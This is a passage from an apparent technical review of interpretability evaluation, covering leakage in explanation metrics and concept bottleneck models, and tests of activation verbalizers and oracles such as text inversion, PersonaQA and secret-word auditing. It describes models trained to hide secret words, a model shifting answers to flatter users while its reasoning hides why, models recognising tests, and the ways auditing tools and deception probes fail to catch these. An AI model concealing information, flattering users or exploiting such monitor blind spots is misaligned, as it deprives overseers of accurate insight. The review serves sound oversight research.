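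The correction made a large difference on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Hase and colleagues tested a network that wrote each explanation after being given its own answer. The simulator predicted the network's answers 92.31% of the time with these explanations, and human answers 90.11% of the time with human explanations. But the network's explanations had an LAS of −1.31 points, compared with 14.73 for the human explanations. A method that wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing an answer scored 10.32.

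Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 97% on the e-SNLI data, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion. Leakage becomes a problem when human approval is the measure of quality. In 902 ratings from crowd workers, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. The workers were asked to judge how well an explanation supports the answer, so their preference is understandable, but a tool trained to get high ratings from them would learn to leak the answer in its explanations.

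One problem with LAS is that if 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. Another is that the score depends on the simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, the score of the human explanations on the sentence pairs fell from 4.31 to −1.09.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports cases where LAS rewards the leakage it should discount. On a set of true-or-false questions, LAS gave 2.4 points to relevant facts that people had collected for the questions, but 13.1 points to sentences that only turned the question and its answer into a statement. LAS could not be computed for explanations such as "The answer is True", because all of them leak the answer and the non-leaking group is empty.

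Their replacement, RORA, first uses a small classifier to find the words that give away the answer. A language model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the correct label stays the same. An evaluator trained on all the versions learns to ignore the rewritten words, because they no longer predict the label. On RORA's scale, the human-written facts scored 0.115, and adding the answer to them barely raised the score, to 0.119. The restated question scored 0.043 and the bare answer 0.038.

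RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did. But it measures how much a text supports the label, so a strong argument would score well even if the model never used it.

The problem has returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores such reasoning by how useful its opening part is to another model, but that model may copy an answer that appears there. The paper therefore adds a version of the score that gives no credit when a detector finds the answer in the opening part. The detectors are imperfect. Their F1 scores, which combine missed leaks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, range from 0.70 on law-school admission questions to 0.82 on mathematics.

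### Concept scores that contain more than the concept

Some networks have their explanation built in. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks of the form $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts concepts that people have named and $f$ predicts the final answer only from those concepts. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and the final answer is the severity of arthritis. A doctor can read the concept scores, correct one that looks wrong, and see how the answer changes.

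The scores are usually "soft", meaning that $g$ passes on a probability instead of a yes or no, and a probability can encode more than whether the concept is present. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a network that sorts animals using "fur" and "tail". Suppose it gives a cat 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail, and a dog 0.96 for fur and 0.98 for tail. Both animals have both features, so the concepts can't distinguish them. But $f$ can still get the species right every time by comparing the two numbers. Someone reading the scores will think the network recognised the cat by its fur and tail.

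Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this on 36,369 knee x-rays by leaving the network just one concept at a time. A network that passes on only its estimate of that concept should not do much better than a predictor that knows the concept's true value. But when they trained $f$ and $g$ together, the network's typical error in the severity grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor with the true value. When they trained $f$ and $g$ separately, with $f$ learning from true concept values, the network's errors were between 0.58 and 0.79, and its advantage largely disappeared.

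Joint training encourages $g$ to encode extra information, because doing so lowers the error of $f$. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can also happen without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer to both was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It should have been right half the time, but was right 69% of the time.

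Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it varies with the digit's shape even when the answer stays the same. A linear probe's output also depends on the distance from a boundary, so its scores probably carry similar extra information. If a second classifier predicts well from the scores of a "deception" probe, that alone doesn't show that it relies on information about deception.

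Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues had a network decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but gave it concepts for only two of them. A network given the true signs of those two numbers reached an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained concept network reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number.

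### Measuring and repairing concept leakage

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. In its example, a score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict "male". The paper's test resembles the one on the knee x-rays. It orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the final answer, and trains one classifier on the first $\ell$ predicted concepts and another on their true values. It then compares their F1 scores:

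$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1(\text{predicted concepts}) - F_1(\text{true concepts})$$

A positive gap suggests that the predicted concepts contain information the true ones do not. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to estimate this extra information. They tested their measure mostly on synthetic data, and its stability depended on which classifier they used for the estimate.

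Havasi and colleagues' repair starts with "hard" concepts, so that $f$ receives only yes or no. Hard concepts remove the room for hidden messages but usually lower accuracy, partly because $g$ predicts each concept independently and so can't express that fur and scales exclude each other. Havasi and colleagues therefore let each concept prediction depend on the ones before it. They tested the designs on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as the colour of the wings:

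| Design | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, joint training, full weight on concept accuracy | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft scores, joint training, 1% weight on concept accuracy | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard concepts, predicted independently | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, each depending on earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The concept column is strict, counting a photograph as wrong if any one of its 112 concepts is wrong. Even so, the network with almost no fully correct explanations named the species more accurately than the network whose explanations were fully correct for 68% of photographs. Correcting the concepts by hand made the jointly trained soft networks worse at naming the species, because the corrections erased the hidden information, while the hard networks improved.

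For incomplete lists of concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side-channel, a set of unnamed yes/no variables that can carry whatever the named concepts leave out. People may not be able to interpret these variables, but the named concepts no longer have to carry the missing information. The researchers can also estimate what fraction of the useful information the named concepts contain:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

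Here $I(y; c)$ is the information that the concepts $c$ give about the answer $y$, and $I(y; c, x)$ is the information that the concepts and the input $x$ give together. If $C = 1$, the input adds no information about the answer beyond what the concepts give, so a side-channel is unnecessary.

Hard concepts don't fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured more about the digit images than the researchers expected. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out more generally that a component that predicts a concept can also contain other information. They add a training penalty for any information in the component beyond its concept.

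A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than the concept's true value does. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and a fourth, ECBM, scored 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't have to carry extra information about the answer, and they also explain very little about it.

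*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive, and that eliminating it would make these networks impractical under common real-world conditions. This argument seems reasonable for a user who mainly wants an accurate arthritis grade, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads the "bone spurs" score to find out what the network detected.

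### Captions that justify a known answer

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that completes sentences such as "This is a western grebe because...". They distinguish introspection, which explains how a network reaches its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. Their system produces justifications because, they argue, these may be more useful to people who are not experts in computer vision.

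The caption writer receives a photograph and the species that an image classifier has predicted. It learns from people's descriptions of bird photographs, none of which explain a classification. Training also rewards it when a separate text classifier can identify the correct species from the caption alone. Under Hase and colleagues' later definition, this comes close to rewarding leakage. The reward encourages captions to mention what is distinctive about a species, as intended, but it doesn't require them to mention what the image classifier used.

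Hendricks and colleagues also trained one captioning model that received only the photograph and another that received only the name of the species. They compared the captions with human descriptions using CIDEr, a measure of shared phrases that gives more weight to rare ones. The name-only model scored 43.8, slightly higher than the photograph-only model's 42.0. The full system scored 56.7.

A model given only a bird's species has to produce the same explanation for every bird of that species. For downy woodpeckers, it mentioned a red spot on the head, which many of them have, even when the bird in the photograph had none. Two experienced bird watchers still ranked its explanations slightly better on average than those of a model given only the photograph (2.92 against 3.11, where 1 is best and 5 is worst).

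The full system, which received both the photograph and the species name, also relied partly on the name. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled "painted bunting", it described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", which are a painted bunting's colours, not a cliff swallow's. When they gave it a photograph of a Baltimore oriole with the same wrong label, the colours it described were closer to the oriole's, so the photograph had some influence too.

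A follow-up paper, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), added a critic that tries to locate each phrase in the photograph and ranks sentences higher when it can. Human judges found no wrong phrase in about 60% of the resulting sentences, up from about half. The critic makes the captions more accurate about the bird, but a red beak can be visible in the photograph without having played any part in the classification.

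### Higher agreement with people

In all these systems, agreement with human labels can rise while the explanations reveal less about the model. The bird network classified more species correctly when its concepts were nearly useless, and the crowd workers preferred explanations that gave away the answer.

One alternative is to test an explanation on a different input from the one it explains. For example, a model explains why it considers one patient at risk of heart disease, and an observer uses that explanation to predict the model's answer for a similar patient. An explanation that only repeats the first answer is then much less helpful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used this kind of test and found that models' explanations of their own answers helped observers predict the answers of every model it evaluated.

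*Would this change your answer?* (2026) got a less encouraging result with different tasks. It trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour and tested the explanations on five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, the explanations gave the simulators no advantage over reading the transcript alone. After training, the explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour that were often wrong. A test with only weak simulators would have shown an improvement.

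## Does the tool read the model, the input text or its own memory?

Suppose a target model processes text about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and a verbalizer given the model's activations names the currency as the New Zealand dollar. The verbalizer may have decoded the currency from the activations, or it may have decoded only the country's name and supplied the currency itself, since it is also a language model and can name the currencies of most countries. In the second case, an auditor could have learned as much by giving the prompt to an ordinary chatbot.

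*Text inversion* means recovering the input text from activations and answering from that text. *Privileged information* is information about a model that can be obtained from its internals but not from its inputs and outputs. Auditors can already read the prompt, so they use a verbalizer to get privileged information. When they ask an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated, the oracle could recover the prompt and answer from its own judgment of whether the prompt looks like a test. It would then be acting like the human simulator in the vault problem.

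### A baseline that sees only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much, if anything, verbalizers gain from activations. They compared them with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text and the question but no activations.

Li and colleagues used the six factual recall tests from Pan and colleagues' evaluation of their LatentQA decoder. The tests cover a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product, and the constellation that contains a star. Li and colleagues retrained the decoder for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

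On Llama, the decoder and the text-only model both averaged 0.64. On Ministral, the text-only model averaged 0.68 and the decoder 0.61. Patchscopes, which involves no training, averaged 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral. The large advantage over Patchscopes that Pan and colleagues reported therefore doesn't show that the decoder had learned anything about the target model that wasn't in the prompt.

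The results on individual tests were mixed. On Llama, the decoder beat the text-only model at identifying athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), but did worse at identifying which country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

Li and colleagues argue that a decoder with access to privileged information should have outperformed the text-only model, but these tests may be unable to reveal such an advantage. The decoder, the target and the text-only model were versions of the same model, so they knew roughly the same currencies. A decoder that faithfully reported the target's knowledge would score about as well as one that used its own, so the tie doesn't show which kind the LatentQA decoder is.

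### Rebuilding the text from activations

A verbalizer can use text inversion only if the activations contain enough of the text. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate model, an inverter, to reconstruct text from the activations at layer 15. They trained it on 8.8 million passages and tested it on the prompts from the six factual tests, which it had not seen.

Given the activations of every token, the inverter reproduced the prompts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU. Given only the last token's activation, the best inverter scored 13. It usually kept the sentence's structure but lost the details, for example turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

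Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the test questions. The model averaged 0.64 over the six tests when the text was rebuilt from all the activations, the same as the LatentQA decoder, and about 0.3 when it was rebuilt from one activation, a little below the 0.38 of Patchscopes. But the scoring rule for Patchscopes is generous, because the activation is inserted at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and the answer counts as correct if it appears in any of the 32 outputs. When Li and colleagues scored only one output, from the same layer that the inverter used, the Patchscopes average fell below 0.1.

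These results show that text inversion could account for the decoder's scores. But Li and colleagues trained the inverter specifically to recover text, so the decoder may work differently.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used text inversion deliberately. It trained verbalizers to rebuild the source text, without questions or labelled answers, and then tested how well the result answered questions. At first, a Qwen3-4B inverter that read Llama-3.1-8B's activations scored 0.411, below the 0.516 of a question-trained LatentQA decoder. The inverters then went through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. One round raised a much smaller inverter, Qwen3-0.6B, from 0.348 to 0.409, above the 0.374 of a question-trained verbalizer of the same size. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a tool reads more than the input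 text.

### Invented people

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned but the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues built one called PersonaQA. They invented 72 people and gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They used other language models to write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in total. They then trained the target model on these texts but did not show them to the verbalizer.

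In the test, the target model processes a short prompt such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer receives the target's activations and completes a phrase such as "The country of origin for". The prompt contains only the name, so the country has to come from what the target learned or from the verbalizer's guess.

The dataset has three versions. In the ordinary version, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, Li and colleagues swapped attributes between people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are all made up. Gravos Brixuna, for example, comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The scores for country of origin on Llama were as follows.

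| Version | Example | Text-only model | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the ordinary version, the decoder scored twice as high as the text-only model, and on Ministral the difference was even larger, 1.00 against 0.03. These gaps don't by themselves show that the decoder had privileged information, because the text-only model often refused to answer or used up its 20 tokens on polite conversation, while the decoder had learned to answer briefly. A tool can therefore outscore an input-only baseline because the baseline answers in the wrong format.

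The shuffled version removes this advantage, because guessing from the name now usually gives the wrong answer. The decoder's score dropped to 0.03. When Li and colleagues scored its answers against the original attributes, which the target model had never learned, the score for country was 0.94. So the decoder nearly always named the country that the person's name suggested, even though the target model had learned a different one. A human labeller who saw only the name would probably have made the same guess.

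Patchscopes did seem to find some privileged information in the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 on favourite sport and 0.27 on board game. But there are few popular sports or board games, and Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each, so it could have guessed some of the answers. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model 32 attempts and no activations, it scored 0.19 on both.

On the fantasy version, both methods scored zero for all six attributes, even though the target had learned many of the facts. It gave the right country 86% of the time when completing a sentence about where the person was from, and its accuracy on the other attributes was between 50% and 92%.

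A score of zero still doesn't prove that the verbalizer missed something in the activations. The target can recall Veloria when a sentence calls for a country, but it may not when it processes only a name. The verbalizer may also have trouble producing an invented word it has never seen, even if it reads the activation well.

Li and colleagues partly tested for this with a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, in which each attribute has at most ten possible values. They trained linear probes on the activations of 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes averaged 0.25 across the attributes, while random guessing among ten equally common values would give 0.10. The activations therefore probably contained some of the information, but not in a form that a probe could read reliably.

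### When the verbalizer knows more than the target

If a verbalizer fails because it lacks the target's knowledge, one remedy is to teach it the same facts. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on the biographies of 160 of the 200 people the target had learned about, then tested it on the other 40. The LatentQA decoder's average score rose from zero to 0.24. The decoder may have learned to read the target's knowledge, but it had also learned which countries and foods exist in the fantasy world, which makes guessing much easier.

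Li and colleagues then kept the verbalizer trained on facts about the fantasy people, but used an ordinary Llama model as the target. The target had not been trained on those facts, so its activations could not contain the people's favourite foods, and a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The verbalizer averaged 0.27, slightly more than it had with a target trained on the facts, and scored 0.45 on favourite food.

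Lucky guesses explain some of this, since each attribute has few possible values. But none of the correct answers could have come from information encoded in the target. An auditor who used this verbalizer to find out what the target had encoded about Gravos Brixuna could get a specific answer that was correct about him but wrong about the target.

The developers of activation oracles have described a similar risk. A target model might represent several clues about a user's nationality without representing that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from those clues and report it as if the target had represented it.

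In another experiment, some information did pass from the target to the verbalizer. Li and colleagues used a verbalizer that had learned the ordinary data and a target that had learned the shuffled data. They gave the target a description of a person ending in "Their name is". The verbalizer never produced the correct full name, but with activations from the last layers it got part of the name right in up to 14% of cases. By those layers the target was about to write the first name, and the verbalizer, a closely related model, could finish the computation. An auditor could have learned the same thing by letting the target write its next word.

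Li and colleagues tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, mostly on short factual questions. For future tests, they suggest finding inputs to which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, that would be evidence that it reads those activations.

### What activation oracles recovered

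Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on a new version of PersonaQA because the original was not public. They used only shuffled attributes, which prevent a verbalizer from relying on stereotypes about names, but the answers are all real words in its vocabulary. They trained the target models on 500 texts about each of 100 people. The oracles had been trained to read activations from the original models, not the modified ones.

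On the three open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained copy of the model and about 14% for the full activation oracle. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, where adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the oracles extract some information that is in the target's weights but not in the prompt.

Part of the rise from 5% to 14% could come from better guessing. An oracle that answers briefly and names a popular sport will sometimes be right, as Patchscopes was in the earlier experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also used yes/no questions with equal numbers of true and false suggestions, where naming something popular helps less. On these questions, the full oracles clearly outperformed both Patchscopes and oracles trained only on system-prompt questions, which is better evidence that they read something from the target.

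It is unclear how high an oracle could score. The target models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues take this to mean that the activations may not encode the facts robustly. They could not train a linear probe for comparison because an attribute value often belonged to only three to five people. On Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the target models did. If that result holds up, the activations contain facts that the target often fails to use when the wording changes.

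Karvonen and colleagues used single activations for most of the yes/no training examples to limit text inversion. An oracle that receives a whole sequence of activations can often reconstruct the text and answer from that.

They see the limited input as a useful constraint. Predicting the words before a given point is trivial when the input includes them but much harder from an activation, so the oracle has to learn how activations encode information. Without the constraint, it could ignore the activations and answer from the text.

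This constraint ensures that the answer depends on the activation during training, but the oracle can still succeed by extracting the surrounding text from the activation (text inversion). *Building Better Activation Oracles* therefore tries to choose training tasks that an oracle can't solve this way, and reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

### Tasks where nearby text does not help

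*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) tested the public Qwen3 oracles on problems unlike their training data. The oracles' answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and became confidently false when the researchers pressed for details. A post about the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that a language model judged 77 answers about reasoning problems and rated 49.4% of them vague or generic. In one case, the target model was working on how to arrange plates in a circle, but the oracle started describing the letters in "BANANA".

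Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks that an oracle could not solve by recovering the nearby words. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

In the arithmetic task, the target receives a problem and the oracle has to predict the answer before the target writes any of it. The oracle kept producing the same few numbers, answering "10" or "12" whether the correct result was 138 or −8369.

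The flattery task uses moral dilemmas on which the target changes its answer to suit the user. Its written reasoning defends the new answer without mentioning the user's preference, so the text doesn't reveal the reason for the change. The oracle had to distinguish these cases from ones without a stated preference. Even with activations from the whole response, it reached an AUROC of only 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so that figure is probably too high. Both numbers are uncertain because there were only ten prompts of each kind.

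In the missing-information task, the target received either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact removed, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers took activations from neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared word for word in the target's reasoning about both versions. If the oracle could detect that the target lacked information, its answers should have differed between the two versions. They were the same for 53 of the 54 phrases, and the oracle never identified what was missing. It also answered that information was missing 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

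Like the zeros on PersonaQA, these failures could mean either that the oracle can't read the information or that the activations don't contain it. A model that has just read an arithmetic problem might have worked out only the first digit of the answer. Similarly, in the swimming-pool task, a model could write "That means we only need to" without having noticed that a measurement is missing.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, which often happens just after it writes "Wait". About 10% of their answers were correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, which left about 100 of 2,300 cases. To check what the oracles were using, the researchers changed an earlier reasoning step so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the tokens at the point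 of reading the same. Whenever an oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before that point. In one example, its answer changed from algebraic identities to checking the last digit, but the words "units digit" had just appeared in the text.

The oracle's own knowledge caused a different problem in a test on censored topics. Qwen models have learned about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but often avoid discussing them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what information the target was withholding. The oracle is also a modified Qwen model, so it could answer from memory. It sometimes revealed more without the target's activations than with them. Training it as an oracle seems to have weakened its tendency to avoid censored subjects, so its answers could be historically accurate but reveal very little about the target's activations.

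A few results are harder to explain by either shortcut. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the target's activations, too little to noticeably affect its writing. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read only the text did not. The oracles also did well at tasks close to their training, such as predicting the previous token, where they had an F1 score of 45%, compared with 19.5% for a language model that saw only the text at the point of reading.

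Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include a run with the activations removed and tasks that control for text inversion. They think the weaknesses are fixable. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* suggests training oracles on the target model's own reasoning instead of web pages, and teaching them to express uncertainty.

### The same text in different models

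A direct way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with the verbalizer half of a natural language autoencoder. The paper gave the same user message to three copies of one base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbalizer had been trained only on the base model.

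The verbalizer produced a different readout for each of the three models. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's memory can explain the differences, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time. The differences were also not just noise, because the readouts tended to name the secret word when they were relevant at all.

This is strong evidence that a verbalizer can read something specific to the target. But the test used a single word that training had made prominent in the model, and an ordinary fact about one of 100 people may leave a much weaker trace. A test like this also doesn't show that every claim in the readout comes from the target, since a verbalizer could read the secret word from the activation and make up the rest of the sentence.

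### Blind spots for a concept in the training activations

In both of these successful tests, the verbalizer had trained on the original model before anyone planted a secret in a copy. An auditor might not have a clean earlier version and might need to train an oracle on the suspicious model itself. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that, contrary to what one would expect, such an oracle does not become a specialist in that model.

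They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained a separate activation oracle on the activations of each copy, using the same questions and answers every time. All the oracles started from the original Qwen model, which had not been trained to keep a secret, and differed only in which copy's activations they were trained on.

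Bersia and Gaintseva asked the oracles to name the secret words. The results below are for models that gave helpful hints and were trained only on the secret-word game.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or a close association |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

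The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was therefore unusually bad at finding "leaf", but could still find other words. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to keep both "leaf" and "moon" secret. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. So which word an oracle had trouble finding depended on its own training, not on the model it was reading.

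The training labels may explain this blind spot. The secret word left a trace in the "leaf" model's activations even when the conversation was about something else. The labels described film reviews, verb tenses and system prompts, and very rarely involved leaves. An oracle that mentioned leaves whenever it detected the trace would nearly always have been marked wrong, so it would have been trained to ignore the trace that distinguished this model from others. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that the blind spot is specific to one word.

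The information did reach the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations, near its output, could identify the secret word far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23 made the probability of the correct word rise again. The oracle was also often confident when it was wrong, so an auditor could not rely on its uncertainty as a warning.

The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems that the activations contained the secret word. Each word belonged to only a few trained models, so a probe might identify the model by some other trace of its training and predict the word from that. The original oracle's success is better evidence. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and five words. They also found smaller differences between oracles on models that had learned to refuse all requests for the secret, since every oracle performed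 poorly on those.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

Most verbalizers start as copies of their targets, partly because developers expect a model to be good at interpreting its own activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind PersonaQA, tested this expectation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

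In their main experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues studied features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions in its activations that tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the label "city names". They took features and their descriptions from a public database, then trained several explainer models to write the description when given the direction.

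They scored the explainers in two ways. For features that the explainers had not seen, a language model judged how closely each description matched the database label. Whole activations had no labels, so a simulator used the explainer's description of an activation to predict how strongly the target's activations would match its direction at each token of a text. The researchers then compared the predictions with the real values. This second score tests a description against the target model instead of a labeller's opinion. Both scores go up to 100.

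| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features, match with label | Whole activations, match with target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own internals much better than Qwen3-8B or the larger Llama-3.1-70B explained them. On whole activations, those two models did worse than a method that looks up the most similar feature and copies its label. The researchers found the same kind of advantage in two other tasks, predicting how the target model's output would change if they altered an activation and if they removed part of the prompt. For those tasks, they made each change and recorded the target's response as the label, so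 no labeller had to guess.

However, Llama-3-8B did just as well as the target itself, so the advantage doesn't depend on being exactly the same model. It may come mostly from using a similar format for activations. The 70B model has longer activation vectors, so it needs an extra component to convert the target's activations into its own format. Training this component in advance raised the 70B model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so some of what looks like self-knowledge may come from not needing this conversion.

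When Li, Guo and colleagues used the simulator to score descriptions of new features, the database labels scored 43.3 and the descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1. The explainer had learned from labels of this kind, yet its descriptions were slightly more accurate. This is encouraging for tools that learn from imperfect labels, and we would expect it if many of the errors in the labels were random.

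Models show less sign of special access when they describe themselves without this kind of training. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an experiment in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their outputs are. They predicted it no better than they predicted the temperature of other models, which suggests that they were reasoning about language models in general.

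A verbalizer built from a different model than the target may be good enough for recovering text. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored only 0.00 to 0.20 on the six factual tests, although they say inadequate training may be the cause. But in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a Qwen3-4B inverter read Llama-3.1-8B's activations slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B did. This result makes it more practical to test verbalizers whose knowledge differs from the target's. A copy of the target is easier to train, but it shares the target's knowledge, so a correct answer could have come from either model.

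## Why do readouts tend to confirm what the auditor already suspects?

An auditor usually starts with a suspicion, for example that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. That suspicion can shape the result even if the tool was trained well. The auditor picks the concepts the tool can report, words the question, and decides whether a vague answer counts as a yes. Each choice can produce more readouts that agree with the suspicion, whether or not the suspicion is right.

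### What a readout is worth

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model suspected a test in a given transcript. The tool outputs "the model suspects a test" for 90% of the transcripts where the model did suspect one and 60% of those where it did not.

Of 100 such transcripts, the model suspected a test in 20. The tool flags 18 of those 20, but also 48 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 66 flags are correct, so a flag should raise the auditor's estimate that the model suspected a test from 20% to just 27%. If the tool flagged only 5% of the transcripts in which the model didn't suspect a test, there would be 4 false alarms instead of 48, and a flag should raise the estimate to 82%.

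The general rule uses odds. Write $H$ for the auditor's hypothesis and $r$ for the readout:

$$\frac{P(H \mid r)}{P(\text{not } H \mid r)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The auditor starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 raises the odds to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. A ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18 raises them to 4.5, or 82%. Even if the tool caught only 45% of true cases, a false-positive rate of 5% would raise the probability to 69%.

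Auditors usually don't know the false-positive rate. To measure it, they need transcripts in which they know the model did not suspect a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that ground truth is missing for the behaviours these tools are supposed to catch, except where researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

### What deception probes treat as deception

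A researcher building a deception probe first has to decide what deception looks like. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests an influential design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person "making statements about the world". The researcher then inserts the same true statement as the model's reply in both cases, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. It never receives the last five tokens of the reply, so the statement could still turn out true or false at the point where the probe reads it.

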